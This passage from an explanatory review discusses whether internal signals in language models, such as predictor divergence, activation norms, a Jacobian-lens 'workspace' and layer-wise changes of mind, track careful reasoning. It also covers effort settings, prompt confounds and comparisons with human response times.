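A result from the PHi paper fits this explanation. Among the counterintuitive pairs on MATH, a higher PHi loss was strongly linked to correct answers on hard problems but not on easy ones. The paper tentatively suggests that wrong answers to hard problems are often too simple, whereas wrong answers to easy ones come from misconceptions that more computation would not fix. The selection of the pairs could produce a link on its own, but that link would be the same at every difficulty level unless the correlation between the two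 signals also changed with difficulty.

The results for Mistral 7B are harder to reconcile with the explanation. They had the same sign as MiMo's, even though the version tested is an ordinary instruction-tuned model like Llama 3.2 3B and might be expected to oversimplify in similar ways. In these experiments, the sign changed whenever the signal changed. Because the PHi team studied correctness only in Llama, and Herrmann and colleagues studied it only in MiMo and Mistral, the published results can't show whether the model or the signal explains the difference in sign.

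Measuring both signals on the same responses from all three models would separate these possibilities. The two explanations predict different results in half of the cases:

| Model and signal | If the model determines the sign | If the signal determines the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, PHi loss (already measured) | Correct answers higher | Correct answers higher |
| Llama, divergence | Correct answers higher | Correct answers lower |
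| MiMo and Mistral, PHi loss | Correct answers lower | Correct answers higher |
| MiMo and Mistral, divergence (already measured) | Correct answers lower | Correct answers lower |

The experiment would need little compute, since training each small predictor for Mistral took 9 to 11 hours on one consumer graphics card. The experiment should also include a version of PHi loss with access to the latest token, because the original version mixes new information in the text with the model's computation on it.

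If the sign does depend on the model, researchers would still have to show that oversimplifying and overcomplicating are the cause. They could train two copies of one model, one on brief solutions and the other on elaborate ones, and check whether the sign differs between them. They could also compare many models using an independent measure of overcomplication. *DyCon* (2026) offers one, the share of reasoning steps that a model writes after the correct answer first appears. The median share was about 67% for QwQ-32B and 57% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. If Herrmann and colleagues are right, models with higher shares should show a stronger link between low divergence and correct answers. However, this measure counts checking a correct answer as overcomplication.

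Length is a less suitable measure of overcomplication. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 25 models on a reasoning benchmark and found that wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as correct ones. The ratio was 1.86 for GPT-5 and below 1 for only two models. These ratios may mostly reflect the difficulty of the problems. Treating them as a sign of overcomplication would imply that almost no models oversimplify.

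Word choice could also explain why wrong answers have a higher divergence. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a full model with a version whose numbers were rounded to three bits. The two models' predictions differed most at words that express hesitation or open a new line of reasoning, and hardly at all at tokens that carry out the mathematics. If a one-layer predictor has trouble with the same words, and wrong answers contain more of them, wrong answers will have a higher average divergence even if the model does no extra computation. Recalculating the selection rates without those words would show how much they matter.

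Chen and colleagues found that the deep-thinking ratio was usually higher for correct answers, which agrees with the PHi loss result. But they used yet another set of models and probably pooled different questions, so their finding can't settle the conflict.

### How the predictor's strength changes the signal

Divergence measures a gap between two predictors, so it depends on the small one as much as on the full model. If the small predictor were as capable as the full model, the divergence would always be zero. If it knew nothing and gave all V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, the formula would reduce to

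divergence = log₂ V − entropy of the full model's prediction

In the example with "Rome" and "Paris", this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, as in the middle row of the table. With such a weak predictor, divergence measures only the full model's confidence. Confident answers are more often right in these experiments, so higher divergence would probably accompany correct answers, the reverse of what Herrmann and colleagues found. The correlation between divergence and correctness could therefore change sign with the strength of the predictor, even if the full model's computation stayed the same.

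Herrmann and colleagues tested predictors with one, two and three layers for Mistral. The average divergence fell from 0.553 to 0.429 as the predictors grew, but the success rate on MATH stayed between 57.2% and 57.8%, so the sign is stable within this range. However, even the smallest predictor was fairly strong, because it started from the weights of Mistral's last layer and received the full model's final vector from the previous token.

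That vector also affects what the signal can detect. If the full model works out an answer while reading the question and stores it in its final vectors, the small predictor may be able to copy the answer from there later, so the divergence is low at the token where the answer appears. The work would have raised the divergence earlier only if it had changed the next-token prediction at that point. PHi loss could register the work earlier, provided that the stored result helped to predict later text. If correct answers depend on this kind of preparation, the two signals could correlate with correctness in opposite directions, even in the same model.

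The divergence also depends on the predictor's training data. The Mistral predictors were trained on 80% web text, 10% MATH training problems and 10% GSM-8k training problems. A predictor trained only on web text would probably do worse on mathematics, which would raise the divergence there even though Mistral had not changed. A higher divergence in law than in mathematics might therefore only mean that the predictor was trained on less legal text.

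The signal would be easier to interpret with a series of predictors trained on the same data, such as a table of word frequencies, one layer, four layers and half the model. Researchers could record the smallest predictor that comes close to the full model's prediction at each token. The table might be enough for a frequent word, while a step that required calculation should need many layers. If correct answers still scored lower than wrong ones on this scale, the strength of one particular predictor could no longer explain the result.

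## How widely information is used inside the network

A careful answer might draw on more of the network than a hasty one. Settling depth can't test this, because it tracks only a single prediction through the layers. A test needs a measure of breadth, which can mean how many units are active, how strongly they are active, or how many later processes use a piece of information. The best evidence is about how many later processes use the same information. It shows that a small set of widely used representations supports multi-step reasoning, but not that answers are better when a model uses these representations more.

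### Three measures of breadth

Counting active units is harder than it sounds, because nearly every number in a language model's vectors differs from zero. The participation ratio deals with this by giving weak units little weight. For a vector of activations a, it is

participation ratio = (Σ a²)² / Σ a⁴

The usual measure of strength is the norm, which is the length of the vector:

norm = √(Σ a²)

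Activity can spread over more units without getting stronger, or get stronger without spreading:

| Activations | Participation ratio | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 4 | 3 |
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 6 |

Neither number shows whether later layers use the activity. To measure how many tasks use the same piece of information, researchers change it inside the model and count the tasks whose answers change to match. If replacing the representation of Kenya with that of Peru changes the model's answers about the country's capital and language but not its continent, two of the three tasks use that representation.

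### Activation strength as a sign of reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Norm* (June 2026), Zhang, Ding and colleagues proposed the norm as a sign of how intensively a model is reasoning. To identify activity that accompanies reasoning, they trained sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a few active features from a large set. The models answered exam questions both with a chain of thought and directly. For each layer, the team selected the features whose average activity increased most when the model used a chain of thought instead of answering directly.

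In the Qwen3 models, the norm and the top five of these features stayed low through most of the network and rose sharply in the last quarter of the layers. The two had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 across the layers of three Qwen3 models and one Llama model. The norm also tended to be higher where the model was less certain of the next token (its correlation with the entropy of the final prediction was 0.52 to 0.67).

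Comparing different layers inflates such correlations, because any two quantities that rise towards the end of the network will correlate. Comparing within one layer avoids this. In layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, the norm was consistently higher when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. But the two kinds of response also contain different words. In the late layers, the tokens with high norms were mostly connectives such as "if", "but" and "so", which are more common in written reasoning.

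Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the link. They split the average vector of a reasoned response into a part shared with the direct answer and a part specific to reasoning. In the late layers, these parts had lengths of about 186 and 117 and were almost at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, with a small correction for the angle, their sum has a length of about 225, so adding the reasoning part lengthens the vector. However, any added content at right angles to the rest, such as a request to answer in verse, would also lengthen it.

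To test whether the high-norm activity matters, the team shrank selected vectors in the last quarter of the layers to a tenth of their length. They compared this with shrinking the same share of vectors at random. Qwen3-14B gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Share of vectors shrunk | School mathematics, high-norm | School mathematics, random | GPQA, high-norm | GPQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
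| None | 96.1 | 96.1 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.5% | 92.3 | 95.1 | 28.8 | 53.3 |
| 1% | 86.1 | 90.3 | 11.4 | 46.8 |
| 5% | 33.6 | 61.3 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

High-norm vectors clearly matter more than random ones, but possibly for producing coherent text rather than for reasoning. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so scores of 11% and 0% suggest that the model often failed to give a usable answer. In one example, the model had to work out how much money three friends shared. With 271 of 2,048 tokens affected at random, it wrote garbled text but still reached the right total of $120. With 91 high-norm tokens affected, its text broke down into repeated symbols. Applying the same treatment while a model copies a passage would show how much of the damage is specific to reasoning.

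The architecture also makes the norm hard to interpret. Qwen3 and Llama models rescale each vector to a standard length before every block and again before the output step. Doubling the length of the last layer's vector therefore leaves the prediction unchanged. This weakens one explanation Zhang and colleagues suggest, that critical tokens need longer vectors to separate the right word from the alternatives. Shrinking a vector in a late layer mainly reduces the earlier layers' contribution relative to what the remaining layers add.

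The total norm per response was much higher on competition mathematics and GPQA than on easier benchmarks, but the total grows with every token, so longer responses could explain the difference. A 2,000-token response has twice the total of a 1,000-token response with the same average norm. The team's method for choosing between answers also adds up norms over all tokens, so it favours long responses. Zhang and colleagues caution that their techniques measure "internal deliberation intensity rather than absolute factual correctness".

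### Does reasoning activate more units?

The same study also measures how evenly activity is distributed within a vector, by applying the softmax function to the vector and computing the entropy of the result. A low value means that a few units dominate. This entropy correlated negatively with the reasoning features in all four models, with correlations from −0.20 to −0.70. Taken at face value, this result means that activity becomes concentrated in fewer units during reasoning.

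But this measure depends on both the spread of the activations and their size. The softmax of (1, 0) has an entropy of 0.84 bits and that of (2, 0) has 0.53 bits, although both vectors have a participation ratio of 1. Since the norm rises in the late layers, the entropy could fall there even if the share of active units stays the same.

Results for the spread of attention over earlier tokens are no clearer. In the three Qwen3 models, this spread correlated negatively with the reasoning features (about −0.5) but positively with the entropy of the final prediction (0.23 to 0.32). None of these figures comes from comparing easy questions with hard ones. A direct test would compute the participation ratio at each layer for questions of equal length and increasing difficulty.

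### Finding concepts that a model could put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that Anthropic's Claude models could put into words, then tested whether other processes in the models used them too. They drew on global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of conscious access. According to this theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing separately, and a small selection of information enters a shared workspace that many systems can access.

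Their method is the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it computes the matrix

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The derivative describes how a small change to layer ℓ's vector at token t affects the last layer's vector at the same or a later token t′. The average is over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a vector by J(ℓ) and applying the output step gives a ranked list of the words the vector tends to make the model write, immediately or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) leaves the vector unchanged.

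Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the final score for "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three texts. The average is 2, so the lens associates that direction with "spider". If the effects are instead 6, −3 and −3, the average is 0 and the lens does not associate the two.

On all six sets of test prompts, the lens found intermediate steps the model didn't write out more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens did. But it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. So the best lens for measuring when a prediction settles may be poor at finding the concepts behind it.

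At a typical token, about 25 of the lens's word directions are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that combinations of so few directions can form. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. It behaves like a workspace from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that range, the lens's readings are mostly noise, and after it they show the next token.

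### Flexible and automatic uses of the same information

The researchers tested what the J-space does by swapping concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a vector has a coordinate of 4 for "Spanish" and 0.5 for "French", the swap changes "Spanish" to 0.5 and "French" to 4 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

In one experiment, a model read eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. Swapping Spanish for French in the model's internal activations changed its answers to match in essentially every trial, both when it had to name the language and when it had to use the language to find something else. For example, when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But after the swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

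The lens revealed the language's name about equally well in all these tasks. A signal that only counts visible concepts would therefore not distinguish information that a task uses through the J-space from information that is just present there.

In another experiment, the relevant information appeared only when the task required it. When the model continued any of eleven passages with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its lines at about the right width, but the lens showed no numbers. When it had to state the width of a line in one passage, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 tokens. When it had to give only the first letter of that number, numbers appeared at even more tokens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answers to 65 and "S", but didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

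A small part of a representation can affect the answer more than the rest of it. For questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of that step into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part contained only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values.

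The measure of shared use varied widely by subject. The 192 swaps described earlier covered 16 kinds of question. Swaps involving countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, while swaps involving numbers never worked. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly visible to the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the lens doesn't match to number words.

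### Which abilities survive without the workspace

The researchers then removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to write next, so that the intervention would affect its reasoning more than its output. Removing directions over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step factual questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

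Across 14 tasks, the effects differed sharply:

| Little or no loss | Performance well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step factual questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Open-ended trivia questions |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Completing analogies |
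| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Decoding simple ciphers and writing sonnets |

School mathematics problems were also affected, but much less when the model wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps then hold results that the workspace would otherwise have to hold.

They interpret the pattern as a division between automatic tasks and those that require flexible reasoning. The answer format could also explain much of it. In every task in the left column, the model chooses from given options or finds the answer in the prompt, while in the right column it has to produce the answer itself. Trivia questions are a useful test because a single fact is often enough to answer them. If removing the J-space does little harm when the same trivia questions are asked as multiple-choice, the format matters more than the reasoning.

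The finding that the model can still do automatic tasks without the J-space could also be circular. The researchers suggest that one could define automatic processing as processing that doesn't need the J-space, which would make the finding true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

One smaller experiment comes closer to testing care, in the sense of holding back a tempting answer. The model read sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. It then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Across 63 such items, removing the implied concept from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name it, but made the model fail about five times as often when it had to avoid the concept. Removing another concept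 of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The early representation therefore helps the model avoid an answer, but the instructions here said which kind of answer to avoid, whereas a careful model would have to recognise by itself that the tempting answer is wrong.

### How many components read the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of shared use in the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how its parts are connected. They measured how strongly the next feed-forward block responds to a given direction. In the workspace layers, the response to J-space directions rose to about ten times the response to random directions. The response to directions written by individual neurons stayed near the random level.

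They then sorted sparse-autoencoder features into six equal groups by how closely they matched the J-space, and checked which group contained the best match for each neuron's input weights. If the J-space played no special role, each group would contain the best match for 17% of neurons. The group closest to the J-space contained it for up to 42%, and the group furthest from it for 6%.

A small set of attention heads, which carry information between tokens, also seems to specialise in passing on J-space content. When the researchers disabled the 1% of workspace-layer heads that did this best, the share of trials in which the model reported a concept inserted into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled random heads.

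These results are good evidence that many components can read the same representations. But they come from the weights, which are the same for every question, so like opaque serial depth, they describe the model rather than any particular answer.

### Variety in the input and effort in the model

A measure that does vary between answers, such as the number of active concepts, may still reflect how varied the input is rather than how much work the model does. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the model's vector changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the model's depth onwards, the vector switched sharply to one country or the other.

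Early breadth can therefore come directly from an ambiguous input. The experiment varied the input but not the difficulty of the task, so it doesn't rule out an effect of effort in the early layers. The lens found no concepts in those layers, but they may be present in a format the lens can't decode.

The number of active concepts in the workspace layers also depends on how closely the input's words are related. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were visible at any point, even counting all the workspace layers together. When the list was 80 words from one category, nearly all of them became visible after the first few, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model was probably representing the category rather than 80 separate ideas.

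Mental work can even reduce the number of concepts present. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and farm animals. At tokens where one topic was visible, the other was visible 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two didn't interfere. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and silently calculate 3² − 2, the overlap was 9%, compared with an expected 29%. If more demanding work crowds out other content, a careful answer could look narrower than a hasty one.

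Changing the question while keeping the text the same can separate effort from variety, as in the line-width experiment. The question has to come before the text because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

### Outside experts and the researchers' replies

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces several experts whom the company invited to respond to the study. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the study. They exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, one of the study's authors, in May and June 2026. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study was still changing then, partly in response to their queries.

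Their theory distinguishes between making information available for flexible use and monitoring one's own knowledge, uncertainty and errors. According to the summary in *J-Space*, they see strong evidence that Claude can make information available in this way, but only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. Checking an answer depends on self-monitoring, so even on this favourable reading, the study provides less evidence of care than of reasoning.

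Dehaene and Naccache also point to differences between the model and the brain, including the model's lack of autonomous recurrent activity, in which signals keep circulating between regions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has no such loops within a single pass, but argue that its successive layers can do the same work for a limited number of steps. This argument reasonably addresses computing ability, but it doesn't show that the layers work like the brain's loops.

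The explanatory article *J-Space* raises a more practical objection, that the lens can miss anything the model doesn't represent in a form ready for words. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their lens is incomplete. It has one direction per vocabulary token, so it shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". They developed an extended version for longer words and phrases, but this version, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the answer too early.

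### Workspace use and the quality of answers

These experiments show that certain representations are necessary for some tasks, but none of them tests whether greater workspace use predicts better answers.

The swap experiments show that a model can use its workspace and still answer incorrectly. When researchers replace "spider" with "ant", the model still uses its workspace to work out the number of legs, but it gives the wrong answer. The same could happen without intervention if the model recalled the wrong animal. Conversely, the multiple-choice results show that a model can often answer correctly with much of its workspace content removed.

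If writing out its reasoning makes a model more accurate and less dependent on its workspace, better answers may come with less workspace use per token.

A proper test would compare right and wrong answers of similar length to the same question and check whether the activity of the necessary intermediate concepts predicts correctness better than the model's confidence alone. It should also record which concepts were active, because a strong representation of the wrong concept would raise a simple measure of workspace use as much as the right one would.

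## Making a model answer carefully or hastily, and comparing it with people

Researchers can ask a model to think hard or to answer quickly, then compare its internal activations. Because the model answers the same question both ways, the question's difficulty can't explain any difference, but the instruction itself might. Prompts can change which answer a model favours, and higher effort settings make it write more, but there is little evidence that either makes the model process each token more deeply. Researchers also compare models with people to see whether the items that slow people down also take a model longer.

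### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Cognitive reflection questions have an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick as saying that almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

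In the workshop paper *Deep and Shallow Thinking in a Single Forward Pass*, Hu and Franke (2024) gave language models questions of this kind without letting them write out any steps. The prompts included contrasting statements meant to trigger deeper or shallower reasoning. These statements, which concerned either general personality traits or a metabolic, physical or social situation, shifted the models' preference between the correct and intuitive answers. Under the logit lens, early layers favoured the intuitive answer even when the model finally favoured the correct one.

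Hu and Franke call their evidence "suggestive", and in a later paper they and a colleague describe the work as exploratory and limited to a few models. A statement about personality gives a model no method for solving the problem. Such a statement may work because careful characters in the training text tend to give correct answers. The prompt could then raise the probability of "5 cents" without making the model check "10 cents". The late switch between the two answers is also ambiguous, because the correct answer may simply take more layers to compute.

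A prompt that changes the written reasoning is easier to interpret. An article from Stanford's business school describes an older version of ChatGPT that gave the intuitive wrong answer about 80% of the time. Adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" made it reason step by step every time. Intuitive errors fell to about 25%, and accuracy rose sixfold to about 30%. Other errors rose from about 15% to about 45%, so they replaced more than half of the intuitive errors that the instruction prevented.

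### Does a model change its mind?

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, studied how 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters switch between answers. Some of their questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois, because it is the state's largest city (the capital is Springfield). Other questions were paired with a wrong answer that was not tempting, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

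At each layer ℓ, they used the logit lens to compute

Δ(ℓ) = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

which is negative when the layer favours the wrong answer. If m is the lowest value of Δ at any layer, the change-of-mind score is

change of mind = 0 if m ≥ 0, and otherwise min(0, Δ(last layer)) − m

A second measure, the time to decision, is the first layer from which Δ never again falls below zero. If the model ends up favouring the wrong answer, it is the last layer. (The paper's formula selects the last layer that meets this condition instead of the first, which contradicts its description.) These invented examples are for a five-layer model:

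| Pattern | Δ at layers 1 to 5 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then correct | −0.5, −2, −1, 0.5, 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Correct throughout | 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong throughout | −1, −2, −3, −2.5, −2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

As the last row shows, the change-of-mind score can be positive even if the model never switches answers.

Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but the change-of-mind score was not higher for logical arguments or questions involving gender stereotypes. The pattern also depended on model size. When asked for capitals where another city was a tempting answer, the smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the wrong city throughout its layers. OLMo-2 13B favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and then switched to the correct one, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct city throughout. A change of mind is therefore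 not a general sign of a careful answer, since the largest model answered correctly without one.

A bias towards frequent words in the lens is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could in principle have created the early preference for Chicago, which is probably a more frequent word than Springfield. Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens favours frequent words in early layers while the raw lens underestimates them, yet Hu, Lepori and Franke got similar results with both lenses where they could compare them.

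### What effort settings change

Many current models let users choose how much effort the model spends on an answer. OpenAI's reasoning models accept levels from none to max, and Claude models accept levels from low to max, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 offer low, high and max, and use max by default.

Higher effort settings produce more text and usually better results. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, and it writes about 2.5 times as many tokens. On a coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 scores 31.4% at high effort with about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5% at max effort with about 75,000.

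Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-OSS's effort level changes only the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. The weights and number of layers stay the same. Yet higher effort makes GPT-OSS-120B more accurate while lowering its deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens whose predictions settle only in late layers. They suggest that higher effort shifts computation from depth to length, with the model revising each token less but writing more tokens.

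By this measure, more effort means more tokens but no more depth per token. It is less clear that the model processes any given step more shallowly, because the ratio would also fall if the extra tokens settled late less often than the others. Suppose a low-effort response has 1,000 tokens, of which 200 settle late. At high effort, the model writes the same 1,000 tokens plus another 3,000, of which 450 settle late. The ratio falls from 20% to about 16%, even though the original tokens are unchanged and the number of late-settling tokens has more than tripled.

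Researchers could test whether effort changes how the model processes a given step by feeding it the same finished response under the low-effort and high-effort prompts. Since the response would be identical, any difference in settling depth would have to come from the prompt.

Within each effort level of GPT-OSS-120B, responses to AIME 2025 with higher ratios tended to be more accurate (r = 0.930 at low effort, 0.862 at medium and 0.796 at high), but when the levels were compared with each other, the more accurate setting had the lower ratio. A developer who used the ratio to check whether a model had responded to a request for more effort would therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

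### Detecting the instruction instead of the processing

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell "careful" activations from "hasty" ones. But attention can carry information from the instruction to every later token, so the classifier may detect the instruction itself rather than how the model processed the question.

A classifier can predict fairly accurately whether a model checked its work, even if it detects only the instruction the model was given. Suppose a model checks its work in 160 of 200 answers when told to be careful, and in 40 of 200 when told to be quick. If the classifier labels every answer under the first instruction as checked and every answer under the second as unchecked, it will be right on 320 of the 400 answers, or 80%. But it can't distinguish checked from unchecked answers given under the same instruction.

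A 2026 forum post, *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, tries to address this problem. The experimenter had Llama 3.2 3B explain simple topics, such as why the sky is blue, in one of five styles: linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive or dialectical. In the final version, every prompt also required plain paragraphs so that the texts would look alike. A classifier was trained to identify the style from features such as attention patterns and changes in the key-value cache, where the model stores information about earlier tokens. It was right about 70% of the time on topics it had not seen in training, compared with 20% by chance.

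The strongest result was for the Socratic style, which the classifier recognised about 65% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, which saw only the text. Across all five styles, however, a simple classifier based on word counts reached about 68%, so the internal features added little on average. With a different training method, the internal features reached 78% and word counts only 14%. But the word-count classifier scored 86 percentage points higher on its training data than on new topics, so it had mostly memorised the examples and was a poor comparison.

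A commenter objected that the experiment seemed to involve only giving a model two kinds of prompt and training a classifier to tell them apart, which could not reveal anything independent of meaning. The experimenter replied by citing a prompt-swap test, in which the system prompt asked for Socratic reasoning but the user's message asked for a linear explanation. The model wrote a linear explanation, and the classifier did no better than chance (50%) at distinguishing these answers from ordinary linear ones.

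The swap is good evidence that the classifier was not just detecting the system prompt. But the user's message was also an instruction, and it matched what the model did, so the classifier could have been responding to that more recent instruction or to the linear text itself. The experiment also used one small model and few samples, so a score of 50% doesn't rule out a modest difference.

None of the five styles is careful or hasty. An earlier version included the closest style, "deliberative", which the classifier recognised 87% of the time and the text-only judge 60%. However, the styles in that version also differed in visible formatting.

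### Separating care from a request for care

A better experiment would measure care independently of the instruction. Researchers could ask a model the same question, one with a tempting wrong answer, many times under careful, hasty and neutral instructions. Partway through each response, they would insert the wrong answer, such as "so the ball costs 10 cents", and record whether the model corrected it. The classifier would see only activations from before the insertion and predict whether the model would correct the error.

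Three tests would then show what the classifier detects:

| Test | If it detects the instruction | If it detects care |
|---|---|---|
| Compare responses to one question under one instruction | Predicts corrections no better than chance | Predicts corrections better than chance |
| Have the model translate the sentence "Think carefully" | Score may rise | Score stays about the same |
| Add the classifier's "careful" direction to the activations under a neutral instruction | No more corrections | More corrections |

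The first test matters most because every response has the same prompt, so the classifier can't rely on differences between prompts. The opening text would still differ, as one response may already contain "let me check". Comparing the classifier with one trained on that text alone would show how much the activations add. The third test could mislead if adding the direction only made the model write more cautiously, so the researchers should also count how often the model "corrects" statements that were already right.

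### Layers and human processing

Hu, Lepori and Franke also compared their models with people. They recorded keystrokes as 56 participants typed the names of capitals, and response times as 41 others chose between two cities. They also used existing data, including the mouse movements of 108 people who categorized animals, for example by choosing whether a whale is a mammal or a fish.

They first predicted people's accuracy, response times and signs of hesitation, such as use of the backspace key, from four properties of the model's final prediction. Then they added one measure of how the prediction had developed across the layers. In many cases this improved the fit, so the layers contained information about what people found difficult that the final output did not. But many other combinations of model and measure explained almost nothing. Larger models were not consistently better, and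 they explained less of the human data on animals than smaller ones did.

The researchers conclude that similar properties of a question may help or hinder both people and models. Because the comparison is between questions, this is evidence about how difficult the questions are. It does not show that a model processes the same question differently when it answers more carefully.

Reading studies have found a similar correspondence on a shorter timescale. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used the logit lens and the tuned lens to calculate how surprising each word was at each layer of 21 models. They then tested how much this surprise improved predictions of human reading data. One collection of stories had data from two tasks. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see the next word. In the slower Maze task, they choose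 which of two words plausibly continues the sentence. The table gives the improvement in fit under the logit lens (log-likelihood × 1,000):

| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Last fifth of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading | 23.59 | 7.11 |
| Maze task | 1.63 | 31.81 |

More generally, early layers fitted fast measures better, including how long the eyes first rest on a word (about 200 milliseconds). Late layers fitted slower measures better, including the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. However, in one set of sentences late layers fitted even the fast measures best, and the pattern did not extend to other measures such as second-pass reading time.

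Context may explain the pattern better than time does. Surprise in early layers resembled that of a simple model that uses only the previous word, while surprise in late layers resembled that of a large model using the full context. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that the Maze task requires people to use more context than ordinary reading does. A 200-millisecond difference in processing a word is also very unlike deciding to check an answer.

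Prystawski and Goodman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (2025), came closer to varying care directly, by putting people under time pressure. Their 162 participants learned how each of five lights in a chain affected its neighbours, then predicted one light from another. Half had only five seconds per prediction. If each step goes wrong with probability p, an even number of errors cancels out, so the chance of a correct answer after n steps is

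(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

With p = 10%, accuracy is 90% after one step and 70% after four. With p = 30%, it is 70% and 51%.

Time pressure substantially reduced people's accuracy even for neighbouring lights, which they had practised. Prystawski and Goodman had expected it to harm mainly the predictions that required several steps. The result suggests that hurried people still reason step by step but make more errors at each step.

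The researchers then trained small eight-layer transformers on the same task and took predictions from layers before the last. Predictions from layer 4 showed a pattern like the hurried group's, and those from layer 6 showed one like the unhurried group's. This method changes the amount of computation without any instruction, so it avoids the prompt confound. Unlike an effort setting, it keeps the same steps but uses fewer layers for each. However, the researchers supplied the sequence of steps, and they acknowledge that the human results might have other explanations, such as careful reasoning that stops when time runs out.

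### Reasoning length and response time

Two studies from autumn 2026 compared human response times with the number of reasoning tokens a model writes, and reached different conclusions. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested 120 people and eight models on 160 short stories. They were given the beginning and end of each story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end people have to make something seem like part of the act. The correct explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

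After adjusting for item length, Arthur found that every model tended to produce longer reasoning on items that took people longer. The correlation ranged from 0.20 for DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, reached 0.33, but the difference from V3 was not statistically significant. Averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B with random sampling raised its correlation to 0.55, from 0.41 for a single run that always chose the most probable token.

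People and models also tended to fail on the same items. Human accuracy was 82.5% on items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% on items it got wrong. Since guessing would give 50%, some of the items it got wrong may be ambiguous or have a doubtful answer key. Ambiguity could lengthen both human response times and model reasoning even if the underlying processes had little in common.

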